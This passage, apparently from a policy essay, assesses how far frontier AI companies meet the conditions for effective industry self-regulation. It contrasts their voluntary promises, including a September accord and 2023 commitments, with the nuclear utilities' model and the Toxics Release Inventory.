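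Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. A handful of companies build the leading models, and a disaster caused by one of them could bring restrictions on all, but unlike the utilities, they compete fiercely and guard their methods. Few of their promises have a measurable target, and outsiders can't see most of the actions the September accord covers. Government institutes test some models, but AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, and the scores for the 2023 promises measured only disclosure. The promises carry no penalties, though officials can retaliate against a company in other ways, and no insurer is known to have as much influence over AI companies as the nuclear insurer has over utilities. The threat of law is real in Europe and a few American states but much weaker at the federal level.
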